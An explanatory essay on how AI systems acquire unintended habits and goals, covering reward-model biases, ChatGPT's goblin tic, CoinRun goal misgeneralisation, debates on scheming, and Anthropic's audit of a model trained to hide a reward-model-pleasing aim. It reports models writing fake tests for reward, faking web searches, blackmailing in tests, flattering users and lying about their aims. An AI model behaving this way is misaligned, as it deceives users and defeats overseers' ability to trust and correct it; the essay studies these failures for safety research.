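This works for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. The researchers asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain formula gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would use, so they gave more weight to tokens the two models were more likely to produce. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" then had the highest reward and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. They repeated the calculation for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

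Neither test shows how much of the difference remains after training on people's preferences, so the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. In one pair of runs, they used about 77,000 comparisons and ranked the whole vocabulary every 1,000 steps. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed.

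The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers trained models on about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and concluded that it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from small models and one pair of values. It did not hold for a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma. The gap between Qwen and each of the other two remained after more than 100,000 comparisons, and it seemed to widen in the 77,000-comparison run.

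The developer of the "love" and "freedom" models trained them on over 630,000 comparisons, and their gap was still large. But the developer's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its biases. The study did not test the method separately, so its results don't show whether ordinary training on that much data would have closed the gap.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model does not protect the chatbot against an inherited bias. If developers build both the chatbot and its reward model from Gemma, the reward favours communion words and the penalty keeps the chatbot close to a model that already favours them. If they built the reward model from Llama instead, the reward and the penalty would push the chatbot in different directions, but the chatbot would then learn Llama's leanings as if they were people's preferences.

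## The reward that filled ChatGPT's answers with goblins

Christian and colleagues studied odd rewards without training a chatbot on them, but OpenAI accidentally trained ChatGPT on one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a reward meant to make ChatGPT playful also taught it to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors, even for users who hadn't asked for a playful style.

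### Tracing the habit to one personality

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

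Staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, which added a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in mentions of "goblin" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
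| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as in all other responses combined (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

That ratio doesn't show the cause. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and the prompt encouraged whimsy. It described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who should enjoy the strangeness of the world.

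OpenAI therefore looked at the training rewards, using Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The users' interests can't explain this, because both kinds of answer responded to the same task. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward favoured, but training would still have made goblins more common, because it strengthens everything in a high-scoring answer.

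OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in scores was, or why the reward favoured creatures. Even a small difference could have mattered. Suppose four answers to a question are equally good, and the reward gives 7.0 to three of them and 7.4 to the one with a goblin. The mean is 7.1 and the standard deviation is 0.17. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, but under GRPO the goblin answer would get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as one right answer and three wrong ones in a mathematics test. In practice, answers also differ in quality, which would dilute the effect.

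### How goblins reached everyone else

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt had risen from 2 to 8 mentions per 100 answers, a rate of 2 per 10,000 without it would have risen to almost 8 per 10,000.

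One reason is that the same network writes answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is only extra text at the start of the input. When training makes "goblin" more likely after the prompt, it changes many of the numbers that also determine what the model writes without it. The Nerdy reward can't correct this, because it never scores answers written without the prompt.

Another reason is that developers reuse a model's answers as training data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, some of which may come from an earlier model or an earlier stage of training. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

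1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

A fine-tuning example gives the model an answer to copy without the reason it scored well. If developers leave the Nerdy prompt out of the examples, the model learns to mention goblins in its ordinary writing. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It says such answers can also end up in preference data, where they could give a new reward model the same bias.

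OpenAI doesn't say how much each of these routes contributed, and its figures are hard to reconcile. During training, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. But between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they grew about 40-fold for users of the Nerdy personality and only 1.6-fold for users of the default one. The second comparison is between finished models, and other parts of their training may have limited goblin mentions in ordinary answers. Even so, mentions grew much less for users of the default personality than the measurements during training would suggest.

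The case prompted a controlled experiment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt for every example, and then tested them with other prompts. One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In some runs, the model first learned the habit with no system prompt and was then trained again under a persona prompt.

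| Training | Answers with goblins under the persona prompt | Answers with goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona prompt alone hardly affected answers under other prompts. But if the model already mentioned goblins without a system prompt, the same training raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts by more than 20 percentage points. This fits OpenAI's feedback loop, in which reused answers could put goblins into the model's ordinary writing, making it easier for the effects of later Nerdy training to spread.

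These models learned by imitation, whereas ChatGPT's habit began with a reward. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on programming problems, where it could get full reward by writing a fake test. After training under a prompt about being an expert programmer, the model did this in 50% of its answers. Under three other prompts, it did so in 42% to 55%, even though one of them told it not to exploit the reward. A habit learned from reward can therefore spread almost completely to other prompts, at least when the training prompt describes an ordinary role.

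### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered out training data containing creature words.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy left out of the comparison. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had produced it.

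Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt. It told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the wording the day before OpenAI explained the problem.

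PC Gamer called this a "band aid" that left the root cause alone. That is fair for GPT-5.5, because an instruction doesn't change the network, and OpenAI even published a command for removing the instruction. Changing the reward and the training data does address the cause for later models. However, a filter for particular words can miss a tic that nobody has noticed, and it can remove good answers. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

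Developers might do better to stop a habit from spreading in the first place. Zhao and colleagues penalised a model for changing the answers it gives without a system prompt. This works like the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, but covers only the behaviour that training is supposed to leave alone. When a small Qwen model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

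Training less may not achieve this. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic, then measured how often the models gave such answers on other topics. The rate on the training topic predicted the rate elsewhere quite well. Shorter training or smaller adjustments reduced the spread mainly by weakening the habit on the training topic too. The study tested different topics rather than different system prompts, but if the same is true of prompts, OpenAI could not have reduced the goblins this way without making the Nerdy personality less nerdy.

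### A reward nobody wrote down

OpenAI intended to give a playful style to people who chose it. The reward was higher for answers in that style, but also for answers that mentioned creatures, although nobody had specified that. The model mentioned goblins more and more often, including to people who had chosen another personality.

It is harder to say whether someone reading the reward would have predicted this, because OpenAI's account doesn't include it. Someone who read the Nerdy prompt might have expected strange metaphors, but would have had no reason to expect goblins rather than wizards or robots. Comparing the scores of answers with and without a particular word would have exposed the bias, as it did in the audit, but only after somebody suspected that word. Counting how often each word appeared in the model's answers before and after training would have shown which words had become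 more common, so nobody would have had to guess where to start.

Under the Nerdy prompt, mentioning goblins was a mild form of reward hacking if it raised the score without making the answers more playful. In answers without that prompt, it earned no Nerdy reward, so "reward hacking" doesn't fit. "Goal misgeneralisation" doesn't fit well either, because a model can overuse a word without pursuing a goal.

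Some commentators have compared this case to the paperclip maximiser. The LessWrong post *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that both involve a narrow reward, an unintended shortcut to it, and behaviour that continues where the reward was never meant to apply. It presents this as an answer to the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that a runaway machine would hold itself back because gaining enough power would require creating a more capable successor, which it might be unable to control. The post replies that ChatGPT's habit spread without any such decision, and concedes that "There is no agent" in the story.

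The concession removes most of the likeness between the goblin case and Bostrom's machine, which chooses actions because they will lead to paperclips. By Armstrong's test, a system with the goal of mentioning goblins would manage to do so from very different starting points. It might steer a conversation about tax towards folklore, for instance, or look for a way round the instruction in Codex. OpenAI reports nothing like this. It describes a word that became more likely, and gives no evidence that the model planned to mention goblins. The case therefore can't refute Gans, whose argument is about machines that plan.

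The comparison is more useful for the beginning of Bostrom's story, where well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a machine a pointless goal. OpenAI's staff also meant well, and their mistake gave a widely used product a pointless habit. It is still an open question whether a similar mistake could give a system a pointless goal that it pursues with skill.

### Habits that are harder to see

People noticed the goblins because the word is rare and funny, and a computer could easily count it. Even so, OpenAI took months after the first count to find the cause. *the goblins are the paperclips* concludes that less obvious side effects, such as changes in how often a model uses its tools, how it formats answers or how confident it sounds, are probably much more common than the ones people notice. The post gives no count, but its reasoning is plausible, since not many users would have complained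 about some extra bullet points or a slightly more confident tone.

A quick test may also miss a habit that is obvious in everyday use. Another LessWrong post, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, asked several models for a single word, ten times each, with no system prompt. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The test didn't reveal GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, although OpenAI had already had to tell the model to stop.

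GPT-5.1 also had a habit that was harder to notice, because its answers looked normal. OpenAI's researchers found that a bug in training had rewarded the model for superficial use of its web tool. It learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour after release. The researchers found the habit with an evaluation built from real ChatGPT conversations. They didn't need to suspect calculator use beforehand because they were looking for deception in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a report on the later model's safety, includes a specific test for the habit. A habit that is neither deceptive nor funny might be missed both by this kind of search and by the kind that found the goblins.

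## An agent that ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin

The reward that taught ChatGPT to mention goblins was faulty, but a network can also learn an unintended goal from a faultless reward. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a series of moves. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally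 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the tests, and randomising its position in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues also found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that more varied training levels prevented the failure in CoinRun.

Other habits were harder to prevent. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained mice with the cheese at random places in an area around the corner, and the habit persisted until that area was quite large.

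In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys, including those it didn't need, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

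### Why a correct reward wasn't enough

The researchers wanted the agent to fetch the coin and rewarded it for doing so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the goal correctly specified because the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. This separates the case from reward hacking. The boat that circled in the lagoon outscored human players on its own reward, while the CoinRun agent did badly on its reward as soon as the coin was moved.

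The problem was in the training levels, where the coin was at the right-hand end. A reward for reaching that end would have given the same 10 points at the same moment, and nothing before it, so training would have changed the network in the same way. Several goals fitted the evidence equally well, as they do for an observer who tries to infer a reward from behaviour.

Someone who read only the reward would have expected the agent to fetch the coin. From the training levels, they could have noticed that running right would work just as well, but they couldn't have been sure which the agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that are easier to learn, because those goals either depend on simpler features or give more frequent signs of success. Running right is simpler than recognising a coin and finding a way to it.

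*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when a wrong goal can survive training. Suppose the return in each level is between 0 and 1, and the coin is somewhere unusual in 2% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin can do perfectly in the other 98%, so its average return is at most 0.02 below the best possible. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best, it may produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, moving 2% of the coins was enough to change most of the behaviour.

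The researchers also prove that a different training method would prevent this failure. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return there. If the agent ignores the coin, its regret is high in levels where the coin is off its route, so the program keeps producing such levels until the agent goes for the coin. If the agent's regret is at most 0.02 in its worst level, its average return on any mixture of levels is within 0.02 of the best possible.

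The proof assumes that training comes close to this ideal. In tests on small grid worlds, existing methods of this kind prevented the failure more often than random levels did, but not always. They also need a program that can generate the revealing levels and a reward that is still correct in them, so they can't help with situations that designers can't simulate.

### What counts as evidence of a goal

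A success rate alone is weak evidence about what an agent is trying to do. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a newly trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right, choosing between the two at random, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking coins, and it ran straight past coins that it could have turned back for.

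Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was trying to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to move right. They made the wall passable, so that an agent aiming for the wall would stop there. In all 114 episodes in which the agent got that far, it went through the wall and kept going, as if its goal was to move right. However, the system's "critic", the part that predicts future reward and guides training, predicted the most reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its predictions.

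The agent may not even have had the goal of moving right. Armstrong's test for a goal requires very different starting points, and although the levels varied a lot, the agent always started at the left. A fixed habit of running right and dodging obstacles would therefore have looked much the same as an effort to get somewhere.

In a much simpler grid world, the researchers could calculate whether a goal explained an agent's behaviour better than a fixed routine. They put the probability of a goal at 99.99% for an agent that went to where its target used to be, and at about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't settle the question for CoinRun.

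Shah and colleagues use a looser definition. A network's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it does the corresponding task well there without further training. The network need not represent the goal internally or want to achieve it, and its behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once. To count as goal misgeneralisation, the network must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise it may have failed only through lack of skill.

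In one of their examples, a useful contrast with CoinRun, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost some for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers paired it with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and did far worse than if it had moved at random.

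The CoinRun agent saw only the game screen, so it had no direct sign that it was missing rewards. The sphere agent received its past rewards as input, so it could in principle have noticed that following its partner was losing points and then looked for the right order itself. Langosco and colleagues deliberately put the coin where the failure was likely, but Shah and colleagues had not designed the sphere agent to fail this way.

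In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for something closer to a stable set of preferences. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never been trained to find, and recorded which it reached first. They tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs.

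The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices from the difference between scores, using the same formula that reward models use for human preferences. For 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, since each training maze contained only one object. The result is good evidence that the choices were not erratic, but an agent could produce the same pattern by heading for whichever object looked more like its old target, without having anything that most people would call a preference.

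Most of the agents were trained on one target and then on another, and they were still drawn to features of the first target after the second stage. If the two targets shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of training could change what the agent preferred. Brown and Young point out that developers also train language models in several stages, although the experiment doesn't show whether the same effects occur in those models. The agents' preferences also depended on details that are hard to guess. Shape generally mattered more than colour to these agents, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

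### Whether reward becomes the goal

If an agent can earn rewards for fetching coins without learning to pursue coins, it might also earn them without learning to pursue rewards. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get the reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task for no reward. A person like this would rather feel the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza and not enjoy it.

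Suppose training has strengthened routines in Turner's trash-collecting robot that are mostly about trash, and the robot later discovers that a person gives the reward by pressing a button. It could press the button itself, but those routines still steer its decisions towards tidying trash. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, which would leave more trash on the floor, so an intelligent robot of this kind would decide against it.

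Turner argues that training favours anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours getting reward, in reply to the objection that training should favour agents that want reward because they should get the most of it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. CoinRun has this structure, with the end of the level in place of the red object.

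The experiments fit Turner's view, especially the one with the sphere agent, which had information about its rewards but didn't act on it. But neither agent understood that it was being trained, so neither could have formed a plan to get reward for its own sake. *Two notions of a goal* clarifies the dispute by separating target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which a learning process uses to judge the results. After training stops, only the target states guide what an agent does. People never stop learning, so in them both processes go on together.

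In a note added in 2023, Turner also limits his claim to methods that adjust the policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan. He excludes AIXI, which is defined as a reward maximiser. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires for reward, and allows that an agent trained on very different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might come to think about reward because the tasks have little else in common. He had not analysed what happens when a network has already learned from human text and so may know what rewards are before receiving any.

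Turner's argument doesn't address whether the goals that form will be good ones. A robot that cares about trash is close to what its designers wanted, but the CoinRun agent was not. Continued learning may correct an agent after a mistake, but *Reward Function Design* warns that correction comes too late for some plans, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward.

### The comparison with evolution

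These experiments show that strange goals can arise, but not how often they do. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure, so they are little guide to how likely it is. They suggest measuring how many of the features that stay fixed in training cause the failure when changed. Without such measurements, much of the debate relies on analogy.

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring. A liking for sweet food helped them find energy, and sexual desire led to children. But natural selection did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes, and once people had the technology, they made ice cream and contraceptives. In an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discuss what trained AIs steer toward and point out that few people queue to donate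 to sperm and egg banks, although a donor could have hundreds of children.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. A system that learns to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks or a mixture of these. Any of them would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a more intelligent system with more options. In *Orthogonality*, they go further and say that the only preferences this kind of training can instil especially easily are complex, weird and unintended ones.

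The CoinRun agent is evidence that AI systems can learn unintended goals, but not that those goals can be complex or weird. It learned a simpler goal than the one its designers wanted, and anyone watching could work out what that goal was. A large system might still learn many simple goals that together make a strange mixture, as people have done, but small games can't show that.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution is a poor model of how developers train networks. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime and far less information than the brain. Training directly adjusts all of a network's parameters. In their view, evolution is more like designing a training method and then leaving it to train the network. They compare ordinary training to learning within one person's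 lifetime. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Quintin Pope, another critic, argues that evolution failed to give people the goal of spreading their genes partly because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it, according to a summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Modern AI systems, by contrast, learn about human values from their training data. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to animal breeders, who decide which traits they want and can check the results before choosing again.

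These differences are real, but they don't remove the problem. Training adjusted the CoinRun agent's network directly, and every training level showed it the coin, yet the agent learned to run to the right. The child in the moneylending example already has a brain that readily absorbs other people's morals. The two sides disagree partly about whether a network generalises in a similar way.

The objections are stronger on whether developers can correct a bad goal. Evolution could not expose early humans to contraceptives and favour those who had children anyway, whereas Langosco and colleagues could move 2% of the coins. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can't do this for the most important case, an AI powerful enough to overcome any attempt to stop it, because they would have to get it right the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate levels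 of power, where developers can find and correct mistakes. Which side is right depends partly on whether a goal that causes trouble in a very powerful AI is also noticeable in less powerful ones.

### Counting the goals that fit

Another argument for expecting strange goals doesn't depend on evolution. Many goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but only a few of them are what the designers wanted. Unless there is some reason to expect training to pick one of those few, it will probably pick a goal the designers didn't want. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives this as the general form of a counting argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a version about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training only to protect some other goal.

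Nora Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 9,999. A network that gets those right could give any answers to the rest, and nearly every possible set of answers is wrong. If each set were equally likely, training would practically never produce a network that could add, but networks trained this way do get new sums right.

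Belrose and Pope also show that the bad networks exist. Other researchers found some by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside its training data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new examples. Many had numerical settings close to those of the good networks, but ordinary training did not produce them. Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument is mistaken because it treats every possibility as equally likely without a reason.

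The CoinRun result supports them up to a point. An enormous number of rules would lead an agent to the coin in the 2% of levels where it had moved and make the agent do something absurd everywhere else, but training produced agents that mostly went for the coin. The original agent also learned a simple rule that worked in new levels, but it was the wrong one. In the arithmetic experiment, the new sums were the same kind of problem as the old ones, and addition was the simple rule that fitted them. When two simple rules fit the training data, networks' preference for simple rules isn't enough to predict which one they will learn.

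A defender of the counting argument can therefore give more weight to goals that training is more likely to produce. The comparison with arithmetic doesn't apply to that version, but its conclusion depends on the weights, which nobody has measured for large systems. Carlsmith prefers to argue only that there seem to be many ways for a schemer to arise, so the possibility deserves serious attention. Belrose and Pope report that he admits this version is "not especially principled".

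Belrose and Pope's more basic objection is that there may be no exact goal inside the system to count. They take an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where the dots are nearly always flies, both descriptions fit. Belrose and Pope think that neither is the frog's true goal, and that talk of goals is a way of summarising behaviour. If so, training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. We would then describe the CoinRun agent differently, but it would still run to the end of the level when the coin is moved. If designers can't tell which situations a system will meet, they have the same problem whether or not it has a true goal.

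### Learning from human text

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it with rewards, so it might be more likely to adopt the motives of a recognisable character than to develop a completely strange goal. Barnett and colleagues defend a view of this kind, and they take much of their evidence from their opponents.

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite several cases as signs of alien drives. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person. They conclude that these cases fit human drives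 better than alien ones, though they accept the behaviour is harmful.

Some other cases in the same supplement are harder to match with a human motive. Language models talking to each other can drift into gibberish. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models judge to be delightful. In the game Minecraft, a Claude model repeatedly walled players into a small box to try to protect them. Most of these cases are anecdotes, and like ChatGPT's goblins, they are better evidence of odd behaviour than of odd goals. The Minecraft model seems to have had an ordinary goal and a foolish idea of how to achieve it.

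The two sides also disagree about how much to infer from good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model that plays a sea captain doesn't become one, and that a model trained to sound friendly would sound friendly whatever was going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could be equally suspicious of a colleague who brings cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody seriously suspects poison without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust the colleague partly from long experience with other people, whose minds are much like our own, and the two sides dispute how far that experience applies to language models. Still, good behaviour isn't evidence of any particular bad motive just because it fits many motives.

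Experiments on fine-tuning give some support to both sides. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. The examples in such studies have included harmful advice, reward hacking and even unpopular tastes in art. The model may be taking on the character of someone who would give such answers, which would make the result human-like. But a developer who read only the training examples might not have expected the broader change, and a human-like character can still be malicious.

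Carlsmith accepts that alien motives are a real concern but worries about them less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that developers don't need to build systems with long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme. Even a small flaw in a human-like goal could be disastrous in such a system. He thinks a less capable system with more limited aims could have a strange motive and still be safe.

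## Language models that aim at what their grader rewards

Arguments about what a language model is aiming at are hard to settle because nobody knows the right answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by choosing the aim themselves. They trained a version of Claude to do whatever it believed reward models favour and to hide this aim, then asked other researchers to identify it.

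### A model that puts chocolate in recipes

The researchers gave the model this aim in two stages. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe both stages and repeat the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. In the first stage, the model trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it ruins the dish, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The biases are fictional, unlike the odd preferences Christian and colleagues found in real reward models.

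The second stage trained the model to act on the biases. In the Llama version, an answer's reward was the number of relevant biases it followed, so chocolate in a hummus recipe would earn a point. Like Marks and colleagues, the researchers left five biases out of this stage. The first stage had included text about those five, so the model should follow them more often after the second stage if it was learning to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. If it was only learning separate habits, it should follow them no more often than before.

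It did follow them more often. However, Llama's result depended on the training algorithm. The successful version used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it followed the trained biases more often than after the first stage, but the five others less often. They suspect that some of these answers didn't follow one of the five where they could have, which taught the model not to follow it. The same reward can therefore produce something like a general aim or a set of separate habits, depending on the training algorithm.

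Another test used biases that were new to the model. The researchers showed it news articles, one of which described somebody's preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. During training, the original Claude model became more inclined to follow a reward model's preference than, say, a mathematician's. The difference grew by 11 percentage points. Llama's change was small and could have been chance.

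Before the researchers trained Llama to hide its aim, a user asked why it had given the efficiency of photosynthesis both as a percentage and as odds, and it attributed this to a bias in reward models. After the extra training, it replied that it simply found the format helpful. Hiding the aim also helped Llama achieve it, since one of the 52 biases was against answers that admit flaws in the training process.

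### How auditors found the aim

Four teams who did not know the aim investigated the original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025), the three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and samples of its training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed to find it despite extensive efforts.

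The model had learned to keep quiet only when writing as the assistant, so one method had it write the user's next message instead, which sometimes gave away what it knew. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and that having the model continue a third-person description of an assistant worked in 11.4%. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Some of these parts were linked to the hidden aim and became active even when the question was innocent.

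The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, so researchers could repeat the audit many times. A single agent found the aim 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Tools for interpreting the network and for searching the training data were both key to success. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this audit to develop the agents.

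The Llama version is harder to catch through conversation. Once it had learned to hide its aim, having it write as the user or continue a third-person description revealed almost nothing. Asking it directly doesn't help much either. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested this model and ordinary Llama with 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training, and found both models' answers about themselves unreliable.

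Other tools have uncovered many of its biases. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the words a model favours before and after training. The words it picked out, including "chocolate", were related to at least a third of the 52 biases. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With the add-on, the model described 16 of the biases, compared with 2 without it. But its descriptions never mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor could find many of the biases and still miss the aim that connects them.

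The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in four ways. An AI auditor then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Averaged over the auditing tools, it succeeded 51% of the time when the model had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in hiding it, and 22% of the time when the model had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training.

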